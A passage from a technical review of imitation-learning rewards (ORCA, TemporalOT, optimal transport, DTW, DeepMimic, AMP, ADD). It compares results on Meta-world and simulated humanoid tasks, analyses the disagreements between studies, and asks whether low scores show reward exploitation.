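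ORCA without pretraining did better with the distorted demonstrations. On Door-open, its score rose from 0.00 to 1.60. This is probably because the distorted demonstrations are shorter, so ORCA multiplies fewer match scores. If each score is 0.95, shortening a 100-frame recording to between 28 and 36 frames raises the product from about 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.24, which makes the reward much easier to learn from. Because the experiment changed both timing and length, the shorter length may account for some of ORCA's apparent tolerance of bad timing. A test that varied the timing but kept the number of frames fixed would separate the two effects.

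ORCA with pretraining averaged 0.50, but its scores also varied widely between tasks. Five tasks accounted for nine tenths of the total, with Stick-push the highest at 1.25. ORCA scored 0.04 or less on Push, Basketball and Hand-insert.

A second experiment varied the degree of misalignment on Door-open, Window-open and Lever-pull. Huey and colleagues divided each recording into five equal segments and changed the speed of one or three of them at random. They sped segments up by a factor of 2 to 10 in some versions and slowed them by a factor of 2 to 6 in others. They then ranked the versions by the mean absolute deviation of their segment lengths and called the lower half "low" misalignment and the upper half "high".

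By this measure, one long pause can count for more than several short ones. With five segments of 20 frames each, slowing one segment sixfold gives a deviation of 32 frames, slowing three twofold gives 9.6, and slowing all five equally gives zero.

ORCA outperformed TemporalOT at every level of misalignment, and TemporalOT did much worse as soon as there was any. Slower demonstrations hurt both more than faster ones did. The experiment didn't include plain OT or DTW, and it used only one training run per reward for each altered demonstration.

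### The humanoid tasks

Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four positions without falling over. A computer generated each demonstration by interpolating ten poses between the start and the goal. The score is the number of steps, out of 120, in which the humanoid is standing with its arms close to the target.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA without pretraining | 62.7 |
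| ORCA with pretraining | 43.3 |
| Plain OT | 14.7 |
| Threshold | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 6.6 |
| DTW | 5.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-level matching method. That figure compares ORCA with TemporalOT, but the appendix shows that plain OT scored more than twice as high as TemporalOT. ORCA's improvement over plain OT is about threefold with pretraining and a little over fourfold without it. On the task of lowering both arms, plain OT's score of 30.4 is within the margin of error of ORCA's 33.4.

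The use of confidence scores may have favoured ORCA. The frame distance relied on a network that could be badly wrong about unfamiliar images, such as those of a fallen figure, so the program multiplied each imitation reward by a confidence score between 0 and 1. ORCA's reward is positive, so low confidence lowers it. The transport and DTW rewards are negative as Huey and colleagues define them, so low confidence raises them towards zero. Unless the program first shifted these rewards above zero, the agent could gain by getting into poses with low confidence scores. A separate reward for staying upright would have worked against this.

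### The disagreement over plain optimal transport

When the agent and the demonstration move at the same speed, the three Meta-world studies disagree about how much TemporalOT improves on plain OT.

| Study | Plain OT | TemporalOT | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 43.5% | 50.0% | Success rate |
| Fu and colleagues | 35.5% | 61.1% | Success rate |
| Huey and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.43 | Return relative to the expert |

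Plain OT's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Window-open, where it scored 0.61 and TemporalOT scored 0.13. Without that task, plain OT averages 0.45 and TemporalOT 0.46. TemporalOT's lack of a clear advantage in that row is puzzling, because it has a large one in Fu and colleagues' results.

Huey and colleagues used the three-frame context cost for all their Meta-world methods, so their version of plain OT was somewhat sensitive to frame order. Fu and colleagues' plain OT compared single frames. Dong and colleagues list a context length of three without saying that it applies only to TemporalOT, so their plain OT may have used it too.

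The results on Stick-push fit this explanation. In Fu and colleagues' study, plain OT succeeded 48.8% of the time and TemporalOT 97.6%. In the other two studies, plain OT and TemporalOT were almost level, at 97.0% and 98.2% in one and 0.31 and 0.30 in the other. Stick-push is also the task on which Fu and colleagues found that the context cost mattered more than the band.

Door-open fits less well. The band mattered more on this task, so plain OT with a context cost should still score lower than TemporalOT. But the two rewards again scored almost the same: 73.1% and 75.2% in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and 1.22 and 1.20 in Huey and colleagues'.

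TemporalOT itself did much worse in Huey and colleagues' study, which is a more serious difficulty. On Basketball, it succeeded in more than 94% of runs in each of the other two studies, but in theirs its relative return was only 0.08. TemporalOT used a three-frame context in all three studies, so the context cost can't explain why its score was so low.

Huey and colleagues also gave their policies a clock. Under TemporalOT, the reward for a frame depends on when the agent reaches it, so a clock should help TemporalOT at least as much as plain OT and, if anything, widen the gap between them. This is only a prediction, because none of the three studies trained the same agents with and without a clock.

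The difference in scoring could explain more. An agent that always gets the ball over the basket, but only a few steps before the end, has a 100% success rate by Fu and colleagues' measure and a very low relative return by Huey and colleagues'. If the TemporalOT agents tended to finish late, the two studies would disagree about TemporalOT even if the agents behaved identically in both.

The studies also differed in the number of demonstrations and the size of the policy networks. The entropy term may matter too, because Huey and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 1, which is large for cosine distances. Before the algorithm balances the rows and columns, a frame whose distance is 0.2 greater still gets 82% as much weight, so the alignment barely distinguishes good matches from poor ones.

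Resolving the disagreement would require training agents with each reward on the same demonstrations, with and without the context cost and the clock, and reporting both scores. The evidence so far shows that plain OT can teach some ordered tasks at matched speed, but it doesn't show how much the band adds.

### Tracking a motion clip

The fourth comparison covers whole-body movement instead of robot arms. Peng used the MimicKit library to train a simulated humanoid on 11 motion-capture clips. He compared DeepMimic, whose reward is time-indexed, with AMP, whose reward matches distributions. He also included ADD (Adversarial Differential Discriminator), which learns its reward with a discriminator, as AMP does, but applies the discriminator to the difference between the humanoid and the clip at the same moment. For each clip and method, he trained five policies and tested each in 4,096 episodes.

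The main measure is the position error at each step:

e_t = (1/(N + 1)) · (Σ_j ‖(x̂_j − x̂_root) − (x_j − x_root)‖ + ‖x̂_root − x_root‖)

Here N is the number of joints, x_j is the position of joint j, x_root is the position of the body's root, and a hat marks a value from the recording at the same time t. The table gives the average error in metres for some of the clips.

| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
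|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.062 |

This measure favours time-indexed rewards because it counts lateness as error. DeepMimic trains the figure to keep time with the clip, while AMP does not. Peng observes that AMP can still reproduce the general behaviour well. His second measure, the error in joint velocity, has the same bias because it also compares the two motions at the same moments. To measure how well the movements match apart from their timing, one could first align the two motions with dynamic time warping (DTW).

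ADD and AMP both learn their reward with a discriminator, but ADD's average error is less than half of AMP's, so AMP's errors probably come more from lacking a shared clock than from using a discriminator. The running clip is an exception in position error, but ADD had the lowest velocity error of the three methods on it, so its simulated figure probably kept the rhythm but covered a different distance.

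The training conditions, however, were harder than usual for the time-indexed methods. Peng switched off the rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the clip, because AMP can't use it. He notes that DeepMimic and ADD generally become much more accurate and consistent with the rule on. Without it, the standard deviation of DeepMimic's cartwheel error across training runs was 0.153 metres, which was larger than the average error.

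### Low scores and exploits

An agent can score low in these experiments without exploiting its reward. In Fu and colleagues' study, agents trained on the true success signal never solved Basketball, Door-open, Lever-pull or Stick-push. They can't have exploited that signal, because it rewards only success. Fu and colleagues explain that the agents never succeeded by chance, so they had no reward to learn from.

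Pretraining can have an equally large effect. With the original timing, ORCA scored 0.00 on Door-open without pretraining and 1.45 with it. Both agents finished their training on the same reward, so the failure without pretraining looks like a learning problem. To rule out an exploit, though, we would need to know that the successful agent also earned the higher ORCA return.

The studies show agents behaving in ways the rewards might encourage, such as stalling at an intermediate frame under DTW or moving the arm without the block under a transport reward. Huey and colleagues also show a Stick-push run in which plain OT matches late demonstration frames to early agent frames. That run confirms that the alignment can ignore order on a real task, but it doesn't show that the agent earned more by failing than it would have by succeeding.

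Fu and colleagues come closest to the necessary check. They plot the OT reward over time for two Basketball runs, and the better run generally earns more. But they chose the runs to illustrate how the reward works, and the plot does not compare a successful run with the final behaviour of an agent that failed.

Variation between training runs is also inconclusive. Plain OT's success on Stick-push in their study averaged 48.8% with a standard deviation of 41.5 points, so some agents must have done far better than others under the same reward. Only some agents may have discovered an exploit, or only some may have discovered how to pick up the stick. The training program already computes each run's imitation return, so researchers could save it with the success rate and check whether the failed agents earned more than the successful ones.
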